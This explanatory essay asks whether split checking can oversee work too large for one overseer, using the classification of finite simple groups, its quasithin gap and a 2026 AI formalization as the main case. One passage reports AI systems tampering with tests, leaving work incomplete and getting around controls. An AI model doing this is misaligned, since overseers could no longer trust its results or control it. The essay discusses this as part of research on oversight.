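# Can distributed partial checking oversee work that no single overseer understands?

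## What does it mean to check work in parts?

Split checking, short for distributed partial checking, is a form of oversight in which each checker, a person or program, judges only part of a piece of work. The worker who produces it can be a person or an AI system. People resort to split checking when a result matters and nobody can check everything behind it, but many people can each check some of it.

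Some work is easy to divide into parts for checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who must decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements on speakers and rooms, and the organiser checks one of them at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements, that may be only one chance in 200. But 200 helpers who each checked a different requirement would cover the whole schedule, and none of them would have to understand all of it. This works because a schedule is free of conflicts if it meets every requirement. A long mathematical proof is harder to divide because its parts depend on one another.

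The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every member of a certain family of mathematical objects. Its proof runs to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages. About 100 mathematicians wrote it in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The classification is also the leading example in *Big Math and the One-Brain Barrier* (2019), which defines the barrier as the amount of mathematics that one person has the time and memory to learn. People still rely on the theorem. The group theorist Michael Aschbacher wrote in 2004, in an article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that almost all the major problems open in finite group theory before 1980 had been settled, and he credited a method that depends on having the list.

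People who oversee AI systems now face a similar difficulty. Scalable oversight means methods by which people can judge and correct AI work that is too large or too difficult for them to judge unaided. Definitions of it have stressed either the size or the difficulty of the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 one about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. They expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before difficulty does, and they note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. They propose an oral examination in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who answer without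 AI help. If those people do not understand the piece, its development stops. The scheme is fairly demanding, but the people responsible can divide the work of understanding among themselves, as long as each key aspect is understood by at least one of them.

A single overseer may also be unable to check work because it spans too many specialties. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that no one expert can answer for this reason. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be able to say that it is not heart disease. In the paper's scheme, each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who judges a single option. The rejections alone are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. With four options, a system that avoids the rejected option 90 percent of the time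 has an estimated accuracy of 70 percent. That figure is an average over many questions, so it does not show whether a particular answer is right, which is usually what people want to know about a proof.

### Proofs and their parts

A theorem is a statement derived by logical steps from axioms or earlier theorems, and that derivation is its proof. A lemma is a smaller statement proved along the way. A short example has most of the features that matter in a long one. One theorem says that no whole number leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 is the sum of two squares. Its proof uses the lemma that every square n² leaves remainder 0 or 1, which has two cases. If n is even, then n = 2k and n² = 4k², which leaves 0. If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 and n² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves 1. The sum of two squares therefore leaves 0, 1 or 2, never 3.

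The theorem depends on the lemma. A checker who takes the lemma on trust needs its exact statement but can ignore its proof. A statement like this, through which one part of a work relies on another, is an interface. Somebody also has to check the division into cases by confirming that every whole number is even or odd, which is not part of checking either case.

If nobody had dealt with the odd case, the argument would have a gap, meaning a necessary step or case that nobody has proved. If the author had dealt with it but written (2k + 1)² as 4k² + 2k + 1, that would be a local error, a mistake that experts can repair with known methods without changing the final result. If the theorem itself is false, no repair to the argument can save it. For example, the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares holds for 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 (counting 0 as a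 square) but fails at 21.

In published mathematics, it is not always clear whether a mistake is a local error or a false theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most prestigious mathematics journals. An audit by AI models found that in 7 of these papers, the printed theorem was false because the authors had left out an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and most of these cases seem closer to local errors, since adding the assumption recovers what the authors presumably meant.

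Journal editors try to catch mistakes by sending submitted papers to expert referees before publication. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors. It reports that there is often only one referee, who spends eight to ten hours on an average paper and typically does not read it line by line. Referees look for the places where they expect the difficulty to be. One admitted to reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and believing the second part because it was plausible. Refereeing is therefore already partial checking. When a paper uses methods from several subfields, editors may also ask for a referee from each.

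Referees also have trouble telling a real gap from a routine step left out on purpose. Mathematicians skip such steps because a proof with every detail would be unreadable, so a referee who gets stuck may be looking at either one. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the referee Nick Katz emailed him many questions that Wiles could easily answer, and then one that he could not. Katz had missed the same problem earlier, while listening to Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles eventually repaired the argument with his former student Richard Taylor.

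Referees mostly take as given the literature that a paper builds on. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, recalls refereeing a 104-page paper that relied on several hundred more pages of recent work. It took him weeks, and he did not feel he needed to check every detail. He also describes a common error at the interface between papers. An author states an assumption once, early in an article, and it applies throughout. A later author quotes a result from the article word for word, misses the assumption, and applies the result where it does not hold.

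### Groups and proof assistants

A group is, roughly, a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, gives the example of a cube. There are 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, doing any two in succession gives one of the 24, and each has an inverse. *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Testa, 2026) gives the textbook definition, which is a set with a way of combining two elements into a third that meets three conditions. The grouping doesn't affect the result, so (ab)c = a(bc). Some element e leaves every element unchanged, so ae = ea = a. Every element has an inverse that combines with it to give e.

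Many finite groups break down into smaller ones. The six rotations of a regular hexagon break down into a group of two elements and a group of three, but the five rotations of a regular pentagon do not break down. A finite group that cannot be broken down is called simple. (Technically, it has more than one element, and its only normal subgroups, the subgroups along which a group can split, are itself and the group with one element.) *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) compares simple groups to prime numbers. By the Jordan–Hölder theorem, a finite group yields the same simple pieces however it is broken down, just as a number always has the same prime factors. The comparison is limited because different groups can have the same pieces. The rotations of a cube and the 24 rotations of a regular 24-sided polygon form different groups, but both break down into three groups of two elements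 and one of three.

According to the classification, every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order (such as the rotations of a pentagon), an alternating group, a group of Lie type, or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Most of the work went into proving that this list is complete. The proof has to rule out each way an unlisted group might exist, and a single missed case could mean the list is incomplete. The argument is also spread across multiple works. *FormaTheoria* (2026), an account of an effort to computerise the proof, describes a layered literature in which readers must first work out which results depend on which and reconcile the definitions.

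A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program for writing proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. A small core of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each logical step, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Formalization means rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language. It has been slow, and *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) puts the effort at five to ten times that of writing the original proof. AI has quickly made it faster. In October 2026 Axiom released a formalization of the entire classification of finite simple groups, which its staff had produced in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

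A kernel certifies the formal statement, but people still have to check that it is the statement they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Someone who leaves out "positive" and allows zero can get a formally certified disproof, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Translation errors are common. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formalized statements, had received 511 corrections to its statements by October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*.

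### What checking might deliver

Checking work in parts might produce a true result, a sound argument for the result, or a good reason for outsiders to rely on it. These are easy to confuse because a short proof that any reader can follow usually provides all three.

One key component of the classification itself is true but lacked a sound proof. Cook explains that its 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples, and that Axiom has now proved the component another way. Mathematicians have long joked that Solomon Lefschetz, a founder of modern topology, "never stated a false theorem nor gave a correct proof," as Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) recount in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*.

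In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then 57 and unknown, announced a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers. Granville reports that experts at first hesitated to immerse themselves in such a difficult manuscript by a stranger. The proof was sound, but until they read it, they had little to distinguish it from the amateur proofs of famous conjectures that number theorists receive all the time. Once they started reading, they soon found good reason to believe the proof.

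Outsiders can also have a good reason to rely on a result that turns out to be wrong. In the early 2000s Daniel Biss published work in the *Annals of Mathematics* and other top journals, where it went through the usual scrutiny. A mistake in Proposition 4.5 of the *Annals* paper invalidated its main result. It is hard to blame a reader from another field who had trusted the journal. Such reasons come from institutions and reputations as much as from logic. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) argue that the classification's standing as knowledge is "essentially and ineliminably social".

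Weatherall and Wolfson would object that this leaves out the main purpose of proofs, which they take to be helping mathematicians reason about concepts and understand them. They may well be right about mathematics. It is harder to say how far an overseer can manage without understanding, and much of the interest of split checking depends on the answer.

### Why large proofs are a useful test

Large proofs are better documented than most other kinds of work on the same scale. Mathematicians have published the classification, its gaps and many of its repairs over more than half a century, so a historian can often trace who checked what and when someone found a problem.

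Proofs also have a fairly clear standard of correctness. On what philosophers call the Standard View, a proof is correct if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal derivation. Weatherall and Wolfson deny that this is what makes proofs valuable, but they accept that proofs which satisfy mathematicians can generally be formalized, which is enough for counting errors. A program has now also checked every step of the classification, so we can compare its findings with the results of decades of partial checking by people.

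Errors in mathematics tend to surface eventually. Greiffenhagen found that mathematicians typically discover them by trying to use a result or prove it another way, rather than by rereading the proof. For example, in 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced a theorem about short gaps between primes, and specialists widely believed it even though the proof only sketched some technical lemmas. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan built on the work and seemed to have proved that infinitely many gaps between primes are no larger than 16, which looked too good to be true. They traced their steps back to one of the sketched lemmas and found a counterexample to it.

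Weatherall and Wolfson know of no case where an error in a central, widely credited result went unfound through more than a century of active research. Active research matters because a mistake in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely. The record of errors is therefore likely to be more complete for the parts of a proof that later work relied on than for the parts it didn't use.

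The main difference from AI oversight is that the mathematicians were mostly trying to be right. None of Greiffenhagen's interviewees suggested that authors deliberately left gaps hoping to get away with them, and a failed published proof can seriously damage its author's reputation. Editors might not always know when an author is being deceptive, but nothing in the history of these proofs suggests that deceit was a major source of error. An AI system, by contrast, may have learned in training to produce whatever wins approval. Bodkin and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems left implementations incomplete, tampered with tests or got around the controls placed on them.

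## How was the classification checked, and how did its largest gap survive?

The classification had the parts of a system of oversight, though nobody designed it as one. Mathematicians proved pieces of it, other mathematicians read some of those pieces, and a few people kept track of how everything fitted together. None of them knew for certain how long the proof was. Daniel Gorenstein, a group theorist at Rutgers University, was the closest thing the project had to a manager. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Gorenstein (1978) predicted that the proof would take at least 5,000 journal pages. When he announced its completion a few years later, he estimated 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. The current figure of 10,000 to 15,000 pages dates from 1994 and leaves out unpublished manuscripts. Habgood-Coote and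 Tanswell take the imprecision of Gorenstein's estimates as a sign that even he had a limited grasp of the whole.

### Dividing the proof into cases

To prove that no finite simple group is missing from the list, mathematicians assume that at least one is and consider a missing group, G, with the fewest elements. Any simple group that comes from breaking down a smaller group inside G has fewer elements than G, so it must be on the list. Anyone studying G can therefore use everything known about the listed groups, without waiting for colleagues to finish the rest of the classification. They then have to show that G is on the list after all, or that it can't exist.

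G could take many forms, and the proof needs a case for each. The first big step came in 1963, when Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in a 255-page paper that every finite simple group has an even number of elements, apart from the cyclic groups of odd prime order. If G has an even number of elements, it contains an involution, an element that gives the identity when combined with itself (a half-turn is an example). In 1954, Richard Brauer had proposed studying the elements that commute with an involution, meaning that combining them with it in either order gives the same result. These elements form a smaller group called the involution's centralizer. Brauer and K. A. Fowler proved that only finitely many simple groups can have a given centralizer, so knowing the centralizer narrows G to a finite list.

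In his 2018 progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Ronald Solomon, one of the main contributors, writes that group theorists have for about fifty years drawn the resulting strategy as a box with four compartments: small odd, small even, large odd and large even. The names come from groups of matrices with entries in a finite number system. "Odd" and "even" describe how many numbers the system has, and "small" and "large" describe the size of the matrices. But nobody can assume that the unknown group G consists of matrices, since that is part of what the proof has to establish. Each compartment therefore needed a definition that refers only to G's internal structure, and together the definitions had to cover every possible G.

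In each case, mathematicians aimed to prove a theorem that every simple group with some property X is on a certain short list. These theorems connected the parts of the proof, and Gorenstein told his 1978 audience that most of the major ones would stand even if nobody ever finished the classification.

Choosing the property X took some care. One early case concerned groups in which a certain network of subgroups falls into separate pieces. A subgroup of such a group may have a connected network, so an argument that builds up from smaller groups fails. For one of the case's two parts, group theorists avoided this problem by proving a broader theorem about groups of "sectional 2-rank at most 4", a limit on size that subgroups inherit. The whole case took some 3,000 journal pages.

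Group theorists also found a way to continue despite questions they couldn't yet answer. In 1978 nobody knew whether the Monster, the largest of the sporadic groups, existed. Gorenstein therefore used the term "monster type" for any simple group with the expected number of elements and the properties already worked out. The argument allowed for such a group whether or not one existed. He did the same for a troublesome family called the Ree groups, and he warned that both questions might remain open after the classification was finished. This seems a good way to handle an unfinished part, because everyone who relied on the result could see what was still uncertain.

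### Gorenstein's programme

The classification had no overall plan before the 1970s. Gorenstein proposed one in 16 steps in 1971–72 and presented it in Chicago in June 1972. According to Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* (2026), an early report from their research on the project's history, he went through the cases and explained which ones existing publications covered, which were wide open, where he had an idea of how to proceed, and where he expected trouble. People they interviewed remembered it as a good plan that looked completely unrealistic.

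Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, recalls that in 1972 no leading group theorist except Gorenstein expected the classification to be finished that century. By 1976 almost everyone thought the problem was as good as solved, mainly because of a run of results by Michael Aschbacher. Gorenstein's plan was out of date in several important respects within months, but it had given people a set of separate problems to work on. A newcomer who would have found the whole project overwhelming could contribute by taking up one case.

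It is less clear how the work was shared out. Remmert and Waldecker report that, according to the group theorists, Gorenstein played a fundamental role in assigning tasks and keeping track of progress. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell describe a network with no managerial team and no clearing house for results. Solomon writes that by the time of a 1976 conference in Duluth, Minnesota, a handful of people had "staked their claims" to all the remaining major pieces: Aschbacher, Gorenstein with Richard Lyons, Robert Gilman with Robert Griess, and Geoff Mason. This suggests that people largely chose their own cases and Gorenstein knew who had chosen what, so both descriptions may be right. Remmert and Waldecker are still looking for documents that would show exactly how Gorenstein and others divided the work. None of these histories mentions an agreed rule for when a case counted as finished.

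Some of the tracking was very precise. In his 1978 lecture, Gorenstein divided the classification into four categories. For one, he listed every possibility still open, a single family and 16 individual groups, and he expected colleagues to deal with them within about a year. He left two other categories to a companion lecture by Aschbacher. One of these was the small groups of "noncomponent type", roughly the small even compartment of the box, where the largest gap was later found.

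### Who checked what

Authors were the first to check their own parts of the proof. Group theorists wrote papers together much more often than other mathematicians, so many had a coauthor to catch their mistakes. Journals then sent the papers to referees, whose reports are mostly confidential, but some published reviews suggest how hard the papers were to check. *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarises papers after they appear, asked Paul Fong to review a paper of about 260 pages by Jonathan Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein. Fong, a former student of Brauer, wrote that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". In another review, Gorenstein admitted that he had not read a long argument by John Walter in complete detail. Asked about this in a 1981 interview, he said that the referee couldn't follow it either.

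Other reviewers were more thorough. Thompson, for example, complained in his review of an early paper by Gorenstein and Walter about many mistakes, from factual errors to bad notation. The admissions don't show that the papers were wrong. But at least two experts said in print that they had not followed the whole proof of a theorem they were describing, and their colleagues went on using these theorems.

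People who had no obligation to report on the papers also read them. Solomon writes that until about 1975, individuals and seminar groups always made a serious effort to digest most of the new work, even though it came in papers of 200 pages. Between 1976 and 1980, when the last and hardest cases were coming in, at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints appeared, and the group theorists could not keep up. Gorenstein acknowledged in 1978 that there was "no doubt" that the existing 4,000 pages contained many local errors. He said that most people had been rushing to finish with little time to look back, and that re-examining the entire proof would be the first major task once it was complete.

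A good deal of checking probably took place in conversation. In 1960–61 the University of Chicago brought many of the central figures together for a year-long programme. A similar year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1968–69 cost the US Air Force's research office $133,500, or about $1.3 million in 2025 money. The Duluth conference cost only $8,700. At such meetings, mathematicians could learn about a result and question its author long before it was published. In *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, a history based on the people as much as the papers, Steingart (2012) argues that the techniques spread mostly through personal contact, and that the printed proofs were a kind of shorthand for arguments people had already settled among themselves.

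Talking to an author is an efficient way to find mistakes, because the author can answer in a minute a question that might take a reader a week to work out. But a conversation leaves no record of which steps someone has checked, and outsiders cannot easily join in. For instance, Remmert and Waldecker found a substantial number of relevant papers from the Soviet Union, but little evidence that mathematicians on the two sides of the Iron Curtain exchanged results. Some well-qualified readers may therefore have had little involvement in the Western part of the proof.

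As the papers became harder to read, people relied more on what they knew about who wrote them. Steingart concluded that trust, familiarity and reputation became part of how group theorists judged a proof. Group theorists also came to accept that a proof this long would contain local errors. In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) writes that nobody can write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such a proof is really a proof. Feit wrote in 1983 that most experts expected any remaining errors to be minor or local, and not to lead to new simple groups.

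Gorenstein also argued that so many people had worked on simple groups over fifteen years, often from such different perspectives, that somebody would have come across any important configuration the proof had missed. This is a fairly good reason to believe that the list is complete, but a much weaker reason to believe that somebody has proved every case. A group theorist can study a configuration many times and find no new group in it without proving that none exists.

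The expectation that no more groups existed could also have affected how carefully people looked. In *The Classification*, Ronan quotes a mathematician who worried that someone without a strong conviction that a group existed might have "disproved" a real one. If most authors and readers shared that expectation, they were prone to miss the same errors, and more readers would not have helped much.

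### The quasithin case

The largest gap was in the classification of quasithin groups. These are the groups G of even type for which e(G), a number defined by Thompson, is at most 2, and they make up the small even compartment. The number e(G) measures how large the parts of odd size inside G's 2-local subgroups can be. A 2-local subgroup consists of all the elements of G that leave in place a given subgroup whose size is a power of 2 greater than 1. If e(G) is at most 2, no 2-local subgroup contains three independent copies of the group of rotations of a regular p-sided polygon, for any odd prime p.

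The "small" cases are hard because, as Solomon explains, a general method that works well for larger groups fails there, and identifying the groups takes very detailed information about their internal structure. The plan for the quasithin case was to show that two 2-local subgroups generate the group G, and then to reconstruct G from how they fit together. The expected answer was a family of groups of Lie type and a short list of exceptions.

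Mason had taken on the quasithin case by 1976, and in about 1980 he announced that he had solved it. His typescript eventually ran to 800 pages, but he never published it. In *Quasithin Groups*, Aschbacher (1998) writes that a few people had copies and that Mason had sent it out slowly, section by section. Aschbacher blames the slow release for how long it took anyone to realise that the manuscript was incomplete. Readers may have assumed after each section that another was coming.

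Mason had a sensible reason for not finishing. David Goldschmidt had found a different approach, the amalgam method, which Mason thought was better than his own. Several people were writing beautiful papers with it, and Mason believed one of them would soon produce a new proof of the quasithin theorem. According to Solomon, he therefore abandoned an almost complete paper. He later moved to another area of mathematics and lost interest in publishing it.

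Meanwhile the group theorists had declared the classification finished, though it is hard to say exactly when. Aschbacher wrote in an early summary that, as far as he could reconstruct, it was completed during the summer of 1980, when Solomon supplied the last piece. Gorenstein's 1982 book gives February 1981, but an earlier draft had given August 1980. Wikipedia's article *Classification of finite simple groups* dates Gorenstein's announcement to 1983 and calls it premature, because he had been "misinformed" about the quasithin proof. The variety of dates suggests that nobody had a definite test for completion. Aschbacher also mentioned that at least a thousand pages had yet to appear in print, so one more unpublished manuscript would not have stood out.

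In 1989 group theorists noticed that Mason's typescript didn't treat certain small subcases. Aschbacher wrote a proof of the missing subcases and circulated it in 1992. In his 1995 article, Solomon described the omission as a gap that Aschbacher had filled, although the combined proof still needed editing and nobody had submitted it to a journal.

By 1998 Aschbacher was less reassuring and saw reason to doubt Mason's whole manuscript, not just the few subcases found missing nine years earlier. His own manuscript began where Mason's ended and assumed everything Mason said he had proved. He had read Mason's manuscript only superficially, but it seemed to lack some lemmas even for the part it was meant to cover. He believed Mason could have turned it into a proof with enough work.

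Aschbacher and Stephen Smith decided to prove the theorem themselves. Solomon wrote in a 2001 history that their work would probably be published that year or the next. In a 2018 *Afterword* to that history, he recalls that the mathematician Serge Lang phoned to tell him off, saying that nobody can say a theorem will be proved until it has been. The proof came out in 2004 in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages. It turned up no new groups, so the list had been right. In an article that year, excerpted by MacTutor, Aschbacher wrote that people had found other gaps over the previous twenty years and closed most of them quickly. The quasithin gap was the only one he called serious.

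### Why the gap lasted

The gap arose from an error in the record of which cases were done. Mason announced a result on the quasithin theorem, and colleagues knew that he had written hundreds of pages on it, so they counted the case as closed although no proof had been published. Referees would not have found the gap even if they had checked every line of every published article.

Somebody could have found the gap by going through the list of cases and asking for a complete proof of each. That would have been less work than checking the proofs, but not trivial. For the quasithin case, a quick inspection would have turned up an 800-page typescript by Mason, a capable mathematician. To see that it left out some subcases, a reader would have had to understand how the quasithin problem divides up and compare that with the typescript. Few people could do this, and most of them had their own cases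 to finish.

Using the theorem was also unlikely to expose the gap. The false 2003 claim about gaps between primes was found to be false because it led other mathematicians to a conclusion that looked too good to be true. The quasithin theorem is true, so it never led anyone to a false conclusion. Mathematicians relied on the classification for more than twenty years, and nothing in their results gave them reason to suspect that part of the proof was missing. Those results were good evidence that the list was correct, but very little evidence that every case had been proved.

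The division of labour may have helped the gap survive. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell note that group theorists dropped work when they found that somebody else was doing it. This saved effort in a small field and was probably one reason for the rapid progress of the 1970s, but it also meant that usually only one person or team worked on a case. A second team working on its own quasithin proof in 1980 would have had to deal with the subcases Mason left out, and might well have asked how he had handled them.

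Gorenstein said publicly in 1978 that the proof would need a complete re-examination, and he started to organise one soon after announcing that it was finished. Carelessness among the group theorists is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. The mistake was to announce the result first. Once the theorem was officially proved, people had less reason to spend years on a case that already counted as done.

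### A later gap

Another repair followed in 2008, when Solomon and Koichiro Harada published a proof for a case that the original classification had accidentally left out. This gap was much smaller than the one repaired in 2004 and had a different cause.

One part of the classification deals with groups in which the centralizer of an involution contains either a known simple group or a covering group of one. A covering group is a larger group that becomes the simple group when certain elements that commute with everything are treated as the identity. Gorenstein explained in 1978 that the argument must go through all of these possibilities, and that anyone who discovered a new simple group would have to add all its covering groups too. If the list of covering groups is missing any, this part of the proof is therefore incomplete.

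The list was wrong for M22, one of the sporadic groups Émile Mathieu discovered in the nineteenth century. The covering groups of a simple group depend on another group called its Schur multiplier. In the 1960s, mathematicians published the number of elements in M22's multiplier as 3, then corrected it to 6. In 1979 Pierre Mazet showed that it is 12. The larger multiplier gives additional covering groups, and the classification had overlooked a case involving one of them. Harada and Solomon dealt with that case and found no new simple group.

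A wrong number in one paper caused a second paper, which relied on it, to omit a case. A reader who checked only the second paper could have found a sound argument for every case it listed. To find the omission, the reader would have had to question the list itself or know that Mazet had corrected the calculation. The correction came out before Gorenstein announced the classification, but it seems that nobody went back to every result that depended on the old value. Axiom's machine check in 2026 found further errors.

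### The second-generation proof

In 1981 Gorenstein and Lyons agreed that somebody should write out the entire proof in one place. They recruited Solomon in the spring of 1982, and the project became known as GLS after their initials. They aimed to correct local errors, use newer ideas and show how the parts connect. Aschbacher notes that the original proof also relied on "well-known" results that were scattered through the literature or had never been written down. The three planned to prove these too. They listed the few background results they would take as given, so a reader could see exactly what the new proof depended on.

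Progress was slower than they had hoped. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the first volume appeared in 1994. Six volumes were out by 2005, but the seventh did not appear until 2018. That year Solomon expected the series to have twelve volumes and hoped to complete it by 2023, but the tenth came out that year, leaving two still to come. The estimated length also grew, from 3,000 or 4,000 pages in 1994 to 6,000 or 7,000 in Thomas (2015), *Rewriting the enormous theorem*.

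The new proof has also had trouble where its parts meet. GLS uses the Aschbacher–Smith theorem for the quasithin case instead of proving it again. But the first volume of GLS had defined the small even compartment to include some groups with e(G) equal to 3, in the expectation that whoever solved the quasithin problem would cover these too. Aschbacher and Smith extended their theorem to fit the GLS definition of "even type". Understandably, given the size of the task, they kept to e(G) of at most 2, so the groups with e(G) equal to 3 were left over. In 2018 Solomon wrote that finishing on time depended more on this case than on anything else. Aschbacher had handled it in the original proof under a narrower definition of "even", so his argument needed to be extended.

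This is similar to the quasithin gap in that one team had assumed another would cover certain groups, and the other team did not. But Solomon knew about the mismatch, described it in print, and named the people working on it. The delay was frustrating, but nobody who read his report would have thought the case was closed.

GLS re-examines the theorem, though not fully independently, since its authors also worked on the original proof. Solomon describes two other projects. One, led by Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Gernot Stroth, approaches many of the even groups from nearly the opposite direction to GLS. The other, led by Aschbacher, studies the odd groups through more abstract structures called fusion systems. If all three succeed, most of the classification will have two substantially different proofs, with Feit and Thompson's theorem the main exception. A second proof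 is valuable even if both contain mistakes, because a case missing from one is less likely to be missing from the other.

### Would the knowledge outlive its holders?

The other reason for the second-generation proof was that the people who could explain the first were getting old. Gorenstein warned in 1983 that without a coherent account, the proof might gradually be lost in "the dusty pages of forgotten journals". Steingart calls this "uninvention", a term other scholars had used about nuclear weapons. The papers would still be in libraries, but nobody outside a shrinking group of specialists would know which ones they needed or how to put them together. Steingart also argues that much of the technique had passed from person to person, and if so, some of it was never in the papers.

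This would also make the proof harder to check. Group theorists tolerated local errors because they were confident that experts could repair them. As Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out, that confidence depends on having the experts. A reader in fifty years might be unable to fix an omission that Aschbacher could fix in an afternoon, and could not then tell whether it was a local error or something worse.

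Scientific American (2015) reported that Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon, then aged 66 to 71, might be the only living people who understood the classification proof. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith told the magazine. The four had published a 350-page outline in 2011, partly in response to an article by the mathematician E. Brian Davies suggesting that no single person would be able to comprehend the proof. They had also recruited a few younger colleagues to help with the full version, notably Inna Capdeboscq, who became a coauthor. But many young mathematicians regarded the classification as already done and wanted to work on something new.

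The online magazine Plus wrote that no one in the world completely understands the whole proof, and that Gorenstein had had the best overall view of it. In a comment signed Ron Solomon, a reader disputes this. The commenter grants that complete understanding is a high standard, but says that Thompson, Aschbacher and Lyons understand the proof at least as well as Gorenstein did. He adds that he and Smith come pretty close, and that several others probably do too. He concludes that Gorenstein's overall perspective "did not die with him".

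The comment appears to be by Solomon, who would be in an excellent position to know. Several people had an overview of the classification, even though it was spread across many papers. They knew the strategy, the main theorems and how they fitted together, and they could reconstruct many of the arguments. That is far more than most overseers know about a project of this size.

But it is a claim about understanding, and understanding a proof in this sense does not require reading all of it. Solomon told Scientific American that he didn't know of anyone who had read everything. Aschbacher knew the quasithin problem as well as anyone, but in 1998 he had still read Mason's typescript only superficially. All five people named in the comment were active group theorists in the 1980s, when the quasithin case was thought to be finished. Their understanding of the whole proof had not shown them the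 gap in 1981, though it was good enough for them to recognise later that the gap was serious and for Aschbacher and Smith to repair it.

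## What did a complete machine check find in the classification proof?

The formalization that Axiom released on 26 October 2026 is the closest thing to an audit of mathematicians' fifty or so years of partial checking. In 24 days, Axiom's AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They followed the first-generation proof, which consists of the original articles and later repairs such as Aschbacher and Smith's two volumes. The GLS series could not have served as a complete source because, as the survey *Permutation groups, derangements and connections* (2026) notes, it is still in progress. According to Cureton and colleagues, the project involved 715 papers and books.

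The list of groups did not change. The final theorem in the Lean code is that every finite simple group matches one of the groups that the code constructs. The code has to construct them because the list would also be wrong if it included a group that doesn't exist. The agents had formalized the existence and simplicity of the Monster group by 10 October, about a week after the first of them started work, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), the fullest press account of the project.

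A formal theorem can differ from the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends some tests before relying on AI-written code. In this case, independent experts say they are satisfied, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

### Errors by kind

The agents found errors in the published articles while rewriting the arguments in Lean, so the audit was somewhat indirect. If an agent proved a lemma in its own way without trying the printed proof, a mistake in that proof could have gone unnoticed. An agent could also have blamed an article for its own mistranslation, and *FormaTheoria* warns that mistranslations and real errors are hard to tell apart at first. But the team had good reason to investigate every apparent error and no reason to check printed proofs the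 agents hadn't used, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

Axiom describes most of the problems as minor: typographical errors, errors in tables, and dropped hypotheses (conditions that a result needs but its author left out). It also counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that the team had to resolve. Quanta Magazine, however, reports 96 minor and correctable errors in 47 papers, and 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, mentions hundreds of anomalies in all.

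If the proof had only 96 errors, its 15,000 pages would average about one error every 150 pages. That rate seems too low for work written in a hurry, especially given how many missing assumptions an AI audit found in *Annals* papers. The 96 are probably the errors that somebody thought worth listing. In any case, Gorenstein was right to expect many local errors.

Human readers had been finding the same sort of slip in the second-generation volumes. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues published a list of errata for the series, last updated in 2022, and thanked 18 readers, including Thompson. The entries for the first volume include two wrong references and a wrongly named group in two definitions. These readers had authors to write to and a list where their corrections would appear, which is unusual. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes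 that mathematicians rarely correct published mistakes in public, and that the correction "lives in the folklore of the community". A few specialists may therefore have already known about some of the errors that the agents found.

According to 机器之心, the 34 larger deviations include some slips and missing conditions, as well as problems that required a new derivation. Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, reports that they also include published statements to which the agents found counterexamples.

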